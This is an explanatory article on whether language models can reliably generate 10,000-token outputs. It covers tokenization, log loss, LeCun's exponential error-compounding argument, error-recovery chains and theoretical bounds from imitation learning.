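# How reliably language models generate sequences of 10,000 tokens

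## What it means to get 10,000 tokens right

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. It then adds one of those tokens to the text and repeats the process. A 10,000-token answer, about 7,500 English words, therefore takes 10,000 successive predictions. Some researchers expect small errors to accumulate over that length until the text is worthless. Others reply that the model can correct an earlier mistake later in the text, and that many different texts may be equally good answers.

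A weak paragraph does little harm to an essay, but one wrong line can stop a computer program from running, and one false step invalidates a proof. Errors can also ruin the plans of an AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling software tools and reading the results, because its later actions build on earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suggest that much of the economic value of language models may lie in long tasks like these, and that tests made of short questions can mislead about that value. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* considers jobs that take 16 hours and tens of millions of tokens, far more than the 10,000 discussed here.

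### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into several tokens. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token, "flugelhorn" is four, and the surname "Mangione" is two.

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, or fifteen single-spaced pages. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range equivalent to 6,000 to 8,000 words. The ratio varies with the kind of text and the model. Using the same tokenizer throughout, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted 4.79 characters per token on web pages and 3.93 on poetry. When Anthropic changed the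 tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7, the same input came to between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens. By the conversions in a spring 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words for some Claude models and only 5,500 for others. A later edition gives 128,000 tokens as the most that any current Claude model can write in one output, so 10,000 is well within that limit.

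### One token after another

The rule that ties single predictions to whole texts is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "train" 0.2 after "the", and "left" 0.1 after "the train", it gives the three words together the product of these, 0.01. Any distribution over sequences can be broken into next-token probabilities this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that writing one token at a time therefore does not in principle limit which texts a model can represent. How good a real model's individual predictions are remains an open question.

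To generate text, the model draws the first token at random according to its probabilities, computes a new distribution given that token, draws the second, and so on. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. The model can also take the most probable token every time. Both methods are autoregressive, meaning that the model's output becomes part of its input. Neither has a step that deletes tokens, so a model that has written something false can correct it only in later text.

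In the first phase of training, the model receives real text and predicts each token from the true tokens before it, whatever its own guess would have been. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the text is "the train left at noon" and the model gives "arrived" nearly all the probability after "the train", its next prediction still starts from "the train left". When the model writes by itself, a bad token stays in the text and every later prediction depends on it. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model that never learned to predict well under teacher forcing has a different fault from one that learned to predict well but makes mistakes while generating. Developers now follow the first phase with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.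 This exposes the model to its own output, but according to *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, probably on tasks much shorter than those people now want done.

Many current models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before giving the visible answer. OpenAI counts and bills these as output although they do not appear in the answer, so a one-line reply may use thousands of output tokens. A model can try an approach, find that it fails, abandon it and still give a good answer, so counting every wrong statement in its reasoning would be a poor measure of its reliability.

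### Three standards of success

"Predicting 10,000 tokens" can mean at least three things: reproducing one exact sequence, sampling a sequence that looks like real text, or producing any sequence that meets a goal. These tasks differ so much in difficulty that you can infer little about one from a claim about another.

One way to get 10,000 tokens right is to reproduce a particular text exactly. The usual measure of a model's predictions is log loss, the average of −ln p in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of zero means the model was certain of every token, and a loss of 2 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about seven tokens. By the chain rule, a text of 10,000 tokens with an average loss of 2 nats has probability e^(−20,000), or roughly 10^(−8,686), which is so small that no one will ever see a model produce that text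 by chance.

Two nats per token is a realistic figure. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested dozens of publicly available models on web text collected in August 2026. One of them, a version of the open model Delphi with 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte over three separately trained copies, or about 2.2 nats per token. Larger models do better, but from the way loss falls with size, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that no increase in size would bring it below 0.317 nats per byte, or about 1.6 per token. This floor is an extrapolation, and they put its plausible range at 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte. The true figure for a long document may be somewhat lower, because their passages were only about 1,000 tokens long, and Scheibner and colleagues found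 that prediction keeps improving slowly as the preceding text grows, out to around 10,000 characters. But even at 1 nat per token, the probability of getting all 10,000 tokens right would be e^(−10,000).

A very low probability for an exact sequence of 10,000 tokens is not a sign of a defect in the model or an error in the text. Even a perfect forecaster of a fair coin gives any particular run of 10,000 tosses a probability of 2^(−10,000). Open-ended text contains many similarly arbitrary choices, such as whether to write "large" or "big", or whether to put the example or the rule first. The texts that a model itself writes are just as improbable. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that in a long generated text the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each token, approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions.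 Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible next tokens. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, found that after the first phase of training this entropy matches the log loss. Together, these results imply that if a model with a loss of 2 nats per token stays about that uncertain while it writes, any 10,000 tokens it produces had a probability of about e^(−20,000) before it wrote them.

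Some tasks, such as copying a document or writing out the digits of a long product, have only one correct output, so exact reproduction is the right standard for them. The loss can be close to zero on these tasks because the source or the rules of arithmetic determine each token. To have a 50% chance of sampling all 10,000 tokens correctly, a model needs an average loss of at most ln 2 / 10,000, or about 0.00007 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of 99.993% on the correct token at a typical position. The requirement is looser if the model always picks its most probable token, because the correct token then only has to rank first at each position. Exposure bias has no effect before the first error, because until then the model's output is identical to the true text.

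Another standard is resemblance to real text, which requires a sample to have the character of a genuine document without matching any particular one. The natural test is whether anyone could tell the sample from a genuine document. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved for one type of neural network that next-token training can produce a model that passes a version of this test in which the judge is any algorithm of limited size. A text can fail on resemblance even if no single token is wrong, for instance by repeating itself or drifting off its subject. It can also pass and be false, because a faithful imitation of web pages would include their errors.

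Most people who use a model want neither of these. They want any program that passes its tests, or any proof that a checker accepts, so the relevant probability is the sum over all acceptable texts. Suppose there are e^(19,999.9) acceptable texts, each with the probability e^(−20,000) from above. The model then succeeds about nine times in ten, though it will practically never write the same text twice. The acceptable texts are still a tiny fraction of all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, the size that Scheibner and colleagues give for the open model OLMo 2, there are about 10^(50,012) sequences of 10,000 tokens, and only about 10^(8,686) of them are acceptable in this example.

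### Steps, errors and horizons

When a model's output has to meet a goal, a single token is usually too small a unit to mark right or wrong. A better unit is the step, a piece of work that someone can score, such as a move in a puzzle, a record in a table or a call to a tool. Sinha and colleagues built a task whose steps are about as simple as possible. The model has a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The experimenters name one word after another, and the model must report the running total of the matching numbers.

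Suppose the list has apple = 12, chair = −5, river = 30 and stone = 7, and the words come in that order. The correct running totals are 12, 7, 37 and 44, but a model answers 12, 7, 38 and 45. Its third step is wrong. The fourth total is also wrong, even though the model added 7 correctly, because it started from 38.

Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if the total it started from was wrong. The fourth step above therefore counts as a success. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to and including a given step, so the run above counts as a failure from step three onwards. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen threshold, normally 50%. It also helps to measure the hazard rate, a term from the statistics of lifetimes and breakdowns, which is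 the probability of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Invented results for 100 runs show how the four measures are related.

| Step | Runs faultless before it | First errors at this step | Hazard rate | Task accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% | 78% |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54% | 68% |
| 4 | 54 | 18 | 33% | 36% | 56% |

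The horizon length here is 4. Step accuracy is higher than task accuracy from the second step on because some runs that already contain an error still add correctly. At step 4, 20 of the 46 runs with an earlier error do so. The hazard rate covers only runs that are still error-free, and here it rises. If it had stayed at 10%, as the usual argument about compounding errors assumes, task accuracy would have stayed above 50% until step 7. Measuring only the first step could not have distinguished a constant hazard rate from a rising one.

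None of these measures gives credit for correcting an earlier mistake. If the model had answered 12, 7, 38, 44, it would have ended on the correct total, perhaps by adding everything up again from the start. Task accuracy would still count this as a failure, and step accuracy would count the last answer as wrong too, because 38 plus 7 is not 44. That may be acceptable for a running total, for the sake of a clean definition. But for a program that the model writes, tests and fixes, these measures would count many successes as failures. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, contrasts a model in which errors are permanent with one in which each step has some chance of recovery, for example because a proof checker has rejected a bad step and the system tries again.

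The unit of length needs to be defined as carefully as the error, because an error rate can't be interpreted without it. If 1% of tokens are wrong, a text of 10,000 tokens contains about 100 errors, but if 1% of steps are wrong and each step takes 100 tokens, it contains about one error. Sources use different units. Miranda uses the same symbol for length in proof steps, code tokens, words or tactics (commands in a computer-checked proof), while METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures tasks by the working time a person would need.

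## The argument that errors compound exponentially

The best-known argument that long generation must fail comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the company AMI Labs. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, drew a tree of all possible token sequences and a tree of "correct" answers. A text starts among the correct answers, and each new token has some probability e of taking it outside them. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

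P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Each token keeps the text inside the correct tree with probability 1 − e, and multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of (1 − e)ⁿ that the text is still inside it after n tokens. This assumes that e is the same at every token, whatever came before, that a text never returns to the correct tree after leaving it, and that there is a settled view of which answers are correct. The multiplication is not in dispute, but critics have questioned all of these assumptions.

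Miranda traces the argument to LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun also set it out in a social media thread, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. In the thread, he accepted that training can make e smaller, but wrote that one "cannot eliminate the problem entirely". In his view, a real solution would have to make language models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

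### The formula at 10,000 tokens

The prediction for a text of 10,000 tokens depends enormously on e.

| Error probability per token (e) | Chance that all 10,000 tokens stay correct | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^(−44) | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 690 tokens |
| 0.01% | 37% | 6,900 tokens |
| 0.007% | 50% | 9,900 tokens |
| 0.001% | 90% | 69,000 tokens |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 690,000 tokens |

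An even chance of success thus allows one fatal error in roughly 14,000 tokens, and 99% success allows about one in a million.

The last column comes from solving the formula for length. Write p for 1 − e, the probability that a token is safe, and s for the success rate you are willing to accept. The horizon length H is the length at which p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

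When e is small, ln(p) is very close to −e, so H is about ln(1/s)/e, or 0.69/e for a 50% threshold. The same formula works for steps if p is the success rate per step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 99% of its steps right. The agent's chance of a faultless run falls below one half at 69 steps, or 6,900 tokens if each step takes 100 tokens.

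Because H is inversely proportional to e, halving a small error rate doubles the horizon. If a model improves from 99.9% to 99.95% accuracy per token, its horizon grows from about 690 tokens to about 1,390, although the two versions would score almost the same on a short test. Ten successive halvings would multiply the horizon by 1,024. The algebra behind LeCun's pessimism therefore also gives considerable reason for optimism, because the length of reliable output grows exponentially if developers keep cutting e by a fixed percentage.

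Both conclusions are correct. If e stays fixed while n grows, as in LeCun's argument, the chance of success goes to zero. But for a sequence of 10,000 tokens, n is fixed, and success depends on whether e can fall far enough. The formula puts no lower limit on e, so we can't use it to determine whether that is possible.

The horizon depends as much on the success threshold as on the error rate. With e at 0.01%, the 50% horizon is about 6,900 tokens, but the 99% horizon is only 100. A model can therefore succeed more often than not at a given length and still not be dependable at that length.

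### Whether every token carries the same risk

Wang and colleagues write the probability of avoiding failure as the product of (1 − hazard rate) over all the steps. This formula is exact even when errors aren't independent. LeCun's formula is the special case in which the hazard rate is constant.

There is good reason to doubt that it stays constant from one token to the next. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the last word can make the sentence false, while "of" after "capital" is close to automatic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model on this difference. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, and n − k others, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine. With separate error rates for the two groups,

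P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If a 10,000-token answer has 100 key tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of error, and the other tokens have no chance of error, the answer succeeds about 90% of the time. If every token had a 0.1% chance of error, it would succeed about 0.005% of the time.

How much this helps long outputs depends on how k grows with n. Arbuzov and colleagues consider logarithmic growth, square-root growth, and a fixed upper limit on k. The table below adds proportional growth for comparison. All four cases start from 100 key tokens at a length of 10,000, with an error rate of 0.1% on key tokens and zero on the others.

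| How the number of key tokens grows | Success at 10,000 tokens | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| With the square root of length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Logarithmically (25 more for each tenfold increase) | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| Not at all beyond 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

There is little evidence that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a 2024 measurement by Fang and others, who found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But if that share is fixed, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the chance of success still decays exponentially, though at a slower rate. A text of 10,000 tokens would have 900 key tokens, and with a 0.1% chance of error at each, the chance of success would be 41%. Arbuzov and colleagues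 offer slower growth as a hypothesis, on the grounds that even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions.

A token that doesn't depend on distant context can still cause a failure if it is wrong. For example, a missing bracket can stop a program from running even when the nearby code determines where the bracket should go. Because there are so many ordinary tokens, their error rate has to be extremely low. In the first example, giving the other 9,900 tokens an error rate of just 0.01% cuts the chance of success from 90% to 34%.

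Majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen, raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points in a 2023 study. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite this result, arguing that uniformly compounding errors would produce many failures and no such gain. But voting can produce a gain even when every token carries the same independent risk of error. If 40% of the attempts are correct and the others are spread over many different wrong answers, the correct answer still gets the most votes.

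Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis, and nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The model does show that the average error rate per token is not enough to predict how a long text will turn out, because the outcome also depends on where the errors occur.

### Whether errors arrive independently

LeCun has acknowledged that the argument assumes errors are independent. He called this "a very strong assumption" in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. His slide from January 2024 did not mention the assumption, but the version he showed at a New York University seminar in September 2025 included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Both versions included the claim that the problem is not fixable.

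If errors are not independent, the true chance of success can be higher or lower than (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose a model makes exactly one fatal error in every 10,000-token text, at an unpredictable position. Its average error rate is 0.01%, so the formula gives a 37% chance of a faultless text, but the true chance is zero. Clustering raises the chance of success, because more texts have no errors when the same number of errors are concentrated in fewer texts.

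Errors cluster partly because some requests are much harder than others. LeCun told Fridman that developers can fine-tune a model on the questions people commonly ask, and so cover perhaps 80% of them, but that an enormous set of other prompts remains. If e were 0.001% on the common 80% of requests and 0.1% on the rest, it would average about 0.02%, and the formula would give 12% success at 10,000 tokens. The actual success rate would be 72%, because the errors would be concentrated in the unusual requests, which would almost always fail.

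Errors can also cluster within a text, when one mistake leads to another. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish harmless slips, such as a clumsy synonym, from mistakes on key tokens, after which the model continues fluently and consistently from a false premise. If a model writes that a company was founded in 1987 instead of 1978, its later statements about the company's age will probably be wrong too. These later errors do not change the chance of a faultless text, since they occur only in texts that already contain an error, but they make those texts worse and harder to repair.

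Wang and colleagues collected results suggesting that one error makes another more likely. In repeated runs of a tool-use benchmark called Toolathlon, after a call departed from the standard route through a task, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, controlling for the model and the task. In an older example, GPT-4 working inside the coding agent SWE-agent eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The SWE-agent figures are hard to interpret because a difficult file may cause both failures. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors in a model's history, as Sinha and colleagues did in their study of self-conditioning.

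### Which answers count as correct

LeCun's tree can have as many branches as there are acceptable texts, which answers the common objection that a question has many good answers. *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, a summary of one of his talks, attributes a stricter version to him, in which only one of the exponentially many options is correct. Under that version, almost all open-ended writing would count as failure.

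Having many acceptable continuations lowers e and makes it vary along the text. The first line of a program can name a variable almost anything. If that line names it "total", a later line that refers to "sum" is an error, though it would have been fine after a different first line. Each choice rules out some later continuations, so the model has to use its earlier choices when generating the rest of the text.

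A harder problem for the formula is text that corrects itself. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, checks the product another way, and then gives 408 as its answer. The text left the correct tree at 398 if every statement has to be true, but it never left if only the final answer matters, because a correct ending was still possible. Under that looser standard, a text can hardly ever leave the tree before its last few tokens, since the model could always write "ignore everything above" and start again. The probability e is then a poor guide to reliability, which depends on how often the model corrects its mistakes.

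Fridman made a similar point to LeCun when he asked whether generation might correct itself because the training data pull it towards the truth. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, calls this a completely reasonable rebuttal. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the writer Gwern had objected in 2023 that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer and later revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise along a text. This is a sound reply to the claim that errors can only accumulate, but a single successful correction is not evidence that models correct mistakes often enough to keep up with new ones.

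People sympathetic to LeCun's conclusion also argue that models learn to repair mistakes from examples, and that published text has few examples of repairing serious ones. Small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences are common on the internet, but textbooks rarely include a derivation that goes wrong partway through and is then corrected. After an unfamiliar mistake, the model would have to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and e might rise further. Researchers on imitation learning have derived bounds on how fast such deviations can grow. The objection is weaker now than it was for models trained only to imitate text, because reinforcement learning gives a model practice at continuing from its own output, including its mistakes.

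### Adding recovery to the model

Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula is a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each token, a text that is on track goes off with probability q, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. If a is the chance of being on track now, the chance after one more token is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)r

In the long run, a settles at the value where departures balance returns, so aq = (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives r/(q + r), the share of the text that is on track.

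Suppose q is 0.1%, the error rate at which LeCun's formula gives a 0.005% chance of success at 10,000 tokens, and r is 1%, so the model takes 100 tokens on average to recover. The chance that it is on track at the end is then 0.01/0.011, or 91%. If recovery takes 1,000 tokens on average, the chance is 50%. Even if it takes 10,000, the chance is 9%, about 2,000 times the figure without recovery. Unlike (1 − e)ⁿ, these chances would barely fall if the text were longer.

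The 91% is the chance that the text ends on track, even if it went off track earlier. A typical run in this example goes off track about nine times and spends about 900 of its 10,000 tokens off track. That may not matter in reasoning tokens, or in a program that the model tests and fixes before handing it over, but a 10,000-token report would still contain the faulty passages when someone read it. The chain also assumes that r stays the same however long the text has been off track, whereas r would fall if the model kept building on its mistake.

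Some mistakes are irreversible, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a file. Wang and colleagues therefore use three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. They set q at 3% and b at 5% as illustrations, not measurements. With no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps, and about 5% are clean at the end. Raising r to 25% brings both figures to about 60%.

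Recovery in this model slows the exponential decline without abolishing it. When permanent failures are rare, their long-run rate per step is approximately

qb / (q + r + b)

This rate is roughly the share of time a surviving run spends contaminated, multiplied by the risk b of permanent failure in that state. With q = 0.1% and r = 1% per token, as before, and b = 0.01%, the rate is 0.0009% per token. About 91% of runs would get through 10,000 tokens without permanent failure, and 83% would be clean at the end. Only about 41% would survive to 100,000 tokens. In the long run, survival still decays exponentially, as in LeCun's argument, but at a rate about a hundred times smaller than the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

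The algebra supports part of the original argument. If every stretch of text carries at least some fixed risk of an irreparable error, a long enough text will almost certainly fail. The length at which this happens depends on q, r and b, and it need not be below 10,000 tokens. The values used here are illustrative, so estimating that length would require measuring all three.

### LeCun's position in 2026

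In 2026 LeCun still rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, but he relies less on the argument that token errors compound. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he names three limitations. First, nobody can predict every detail of the physical world, so a system should predict in terms of abstractions. Second, language models lack a world model, which would let them predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan. Third, training on experts' answers always leaves a long tail of questions that the model has not seen.

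In the 2024 lecture, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that autoregressive models are not good for. But in Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next token works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that most information about the real world is much less predictable, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his formula, because a single uncorrected error can ruin a whole proof or program, so compounding should do the most damage in these fields.

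LeCun can reply that the successful systems do more than generate. He told Manyika that there is "no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which produce many candidates and use a second network to choose among them are no longer pure language models. This reply applies less well to a model that finds and corrects an error in its own reasoning tokens, because it does so within ordinary autoregressive generation. In a September 2026 lecture, translated in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, LeCun described such written reasoning as a way to compensate for the lack of reasoning while the network produces a single token.

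He still claims that these models are unreliable. *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese outlet 鉅亨網, describes another 2026 interview in which he said that language models cannot become reliable and safe, partly because autoregressive generation has no built-in way to check its output against the facts. He regarded programming as their most dependable field because people can at least check code afterwards. In terms of the recovery models, he is claiming that r is low wherever nothing outside the model can expose a mistake, and an experiment could test this.

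### A proposed test

Miranda suggested such an experiment in May 2026. Researchers would pair an autoregressive model with a verifier, such as the program that checks proofs in the language Lean, and record how often the pair succeeds at different output lengths. They would then compare the results with three curves: LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ, the two-state chain with recovery, and a success rate that doesn't change with length. If the chain fits best, Miranda argues, researchers should spend less effort on replacing autoregressive models and more on comparing the same models with and without verifiers. The post reports no results.

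The shape of the curve would not be enough to tell recovery from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. A two-state chain with q and r both equal to 0.05% has a success probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ, which falls at first and then levels off at 50%. A set of tasks in which half never fail and the other half fail at 0.1% per token, with no recovery, has the same overall success rate, so no amount of data on success against length could distinguish the two. The experimenters would have to run the same task many times, or record when each run went wrong and whether it recovered.

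## What has been proved about next-token training and long sequences

LeCun's formula takes the error rate per token as given. Training determines that rate, and training on longer texts may lower it. Theorists study this as a case of imitation learning, in which a learner watches an expert and then has to act alone, as when a car learns to steer from recordings of a human driver. For a language model, the expert is whatever process produced the human text, the situation is the text so far, and each action adds one token. Behaviour cloning is a form of imitation learning that trains the learner to predict the expert's action in every recorded situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

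Some theorems have losses that grow with the square of the sequence length, while others have bounds in which length does not appear. These results don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the model and count losses differently.

### How one slip can cost the rest of the text

Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability e when it is in a situation that the expert reached. A classical result of Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, is that over T steps, each worth one point, the learner can fall short of the expert by something on the order of eT² points, up to a maximum of T. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the learner is completely lost from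 then on, it forfeits that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 points in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

expected loss = T·e + (T − 1)·e(1 − e) + … + 1·e(1 − e)^(T−1)

which is about eT²/2 when eT is small. For a text of 10,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.001%, the expected loss is 484 tokens. If each slip spoiled only itself, it would be 0.1 tokens.

This is LeCun's argument with the loss measured in ruined tokens. One factor of T comes from the number of tokens at which an error can occur, and the other from the number of remaining tokens that an error can ruin. If the whole text is instead graded pass or fail, with a loss of 1 for failing, the second factor disappears and the expected loss is at most eT, or 10% in this example.

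The assumption that the learner never recovers from its first error is the worst case of exposure bias. The rate e describes predictions from genuine text, so it doesn't limit the error rate after a mistake. A real model may well continue sensibly, but e alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

The classical remedy is to train the learner on the situations it reaches through its own actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. If a wrong action adds at most a few points to the loss when the expert takes over afterward, the total loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². For language models, this would require people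 to supply the right next token for enormous numbers of flawed machine-written texts.

### A lower bound for every learner

Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss could be quadratic for a learner with a given error rate, which left open whether a better learning method could avoid it. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, ordinary behaviour cloning makes no mistakes at all on Ross and Bagnell's own example after seeing a single demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that applies to every method. They proved that for any learner there is a task on which its expected loss is at least on the order of

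|S| T² / N

where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and even if the learner can question the expert while it practises. Some situations will not come up in any of the N runs. There the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, and one can design a task in which a wrong guess is costly for all the remaining steps. Behaviour cloning achieves the same order of loss when the expert is deterministic, so the bound can't be raised in that case.

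This result doesn't settle how language models behave. The effect of writing a token is known in advance, since the token is added to the end of the text. When the effects of actions are known, Rajaraman and colleagues found a method whose loss grows only as T^1.5 with a deterministic expert, and their lower bound in that setting is proportional to T. Their analysis also treats every situation as unrelated to every other. In language the situations are all possible texts, so |S| is astronomically large, and a learner that couldn't apply anything from one text to another would learn nothing useful from any realistic amount of data.

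### A bound without the length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied a learner closer to a language model. It has a fixed set of candidate models, and it picks the one with the lowest total log loss on the expert's sequences. If one of the candidates is the expert itself, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(P_model, P_expert) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / N

Here P_model and P_expert are the probability distributions over whole sequences, |Π| is the number of candidates, N is the number of training sequences, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities of a sequence, summed over all sequences. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when no sequence has positive probability under both.

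The bound on D² does not depend on the sequence length T. With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.0037, whether the sequences have 10 tokens or 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most D, which is 0.061 here. If the expert's texts pass some test 90% of the time, the model's texts pass it at least about 84% of the time. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues proved a tighter limit on this drop of 4D², or 1.5 percentage points.

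By the chain rule, the candidate model with the lowest total log loss also assigns the highest probability to the complete training sequences. Standard theorems about maximum likelihood therefore apply with each sequence treated as a single observation, regardless of its length in tokens.

If the expert is deterministic, a candidate that differs from it on 0.01% of tokens, at scattered positions, will differ at least once in 63% of 10,000-token texts. Its chance of matching 20 complete expert texts is therefore about two in a billion, and even among a million such candidates, probably none would match all 20. If the texts had only 100 tokens, the same candidate would match all 20 about 82% of the time, but it would also make errors in only 1% of the texts it wrote. Longer texts give a candidate more chances to make errors, but those errors also make it easier to rule out during training.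 The error rate that remains after training therefore falls as the training sequences get longer, whereas LeCun's argument assumes a fixed rate.

Exposure bias also adds nothing to the bound. It has no effect until the model first departs from the expert, so with a deterministic expert the chance of at least one departure is the same whether the model reads the expert's text or writes its own. After a departure, the model can lose at most the value of one whole text, and the bound already accounts for that loss.

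### Where the length comes back in

The quadratic lower bound still holds because its learner needs a separate rule for every step. With |Π₁| candidate rules per step, there are |Π₁|^T combinations, so ln|Π| is T times ln|Π₁|. Language models use the same weights at every position, so this factor of T does not arise. The table gives the order of the loss in Foster and colleagues' analysis of deterministic experts.

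| What earns points | Same weights at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text, up to 1 point | ln\|Π\| / N | T ln\|Π₁\| / N |
| Each step, up to 1 point | T ln\|Π\| / N | T² ln\|Π₁\| / N |

The guarantee is weaker when the expert is random, as it is for human text. The loss can then shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many texts. If a whole text is worth one point in total, the loss still doesn't depend on the text's length.

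Shared weights do not help if longer texts require a more complicated model. Foster and colleagues saw this when they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to complete strings of three kinds of bracket so that every bracket closed in the right order. They then trained a second network of the same design on the first one's completions. With the number of training strings fixed, the second network did worse as the completions got longer. The first network's weights also grew in magnitude with length, which Foster and colleagues take as a sign that the task itself had become more complex. In two other tasks, a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, they lengthened the runs from 50 to 500 steps without making the expert more complex, and the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's stayed flat or shrank.

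The bound is also far from informative at the size of real models. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 11 billion. The bound then rules nothing out until N exceeds 11 billion sequences, or 110 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Counting every setting is a crude way to measure a set of models, and finer measures exist. The theorem is useful for how its terms scale, but nobody could use it to certify a particular model.

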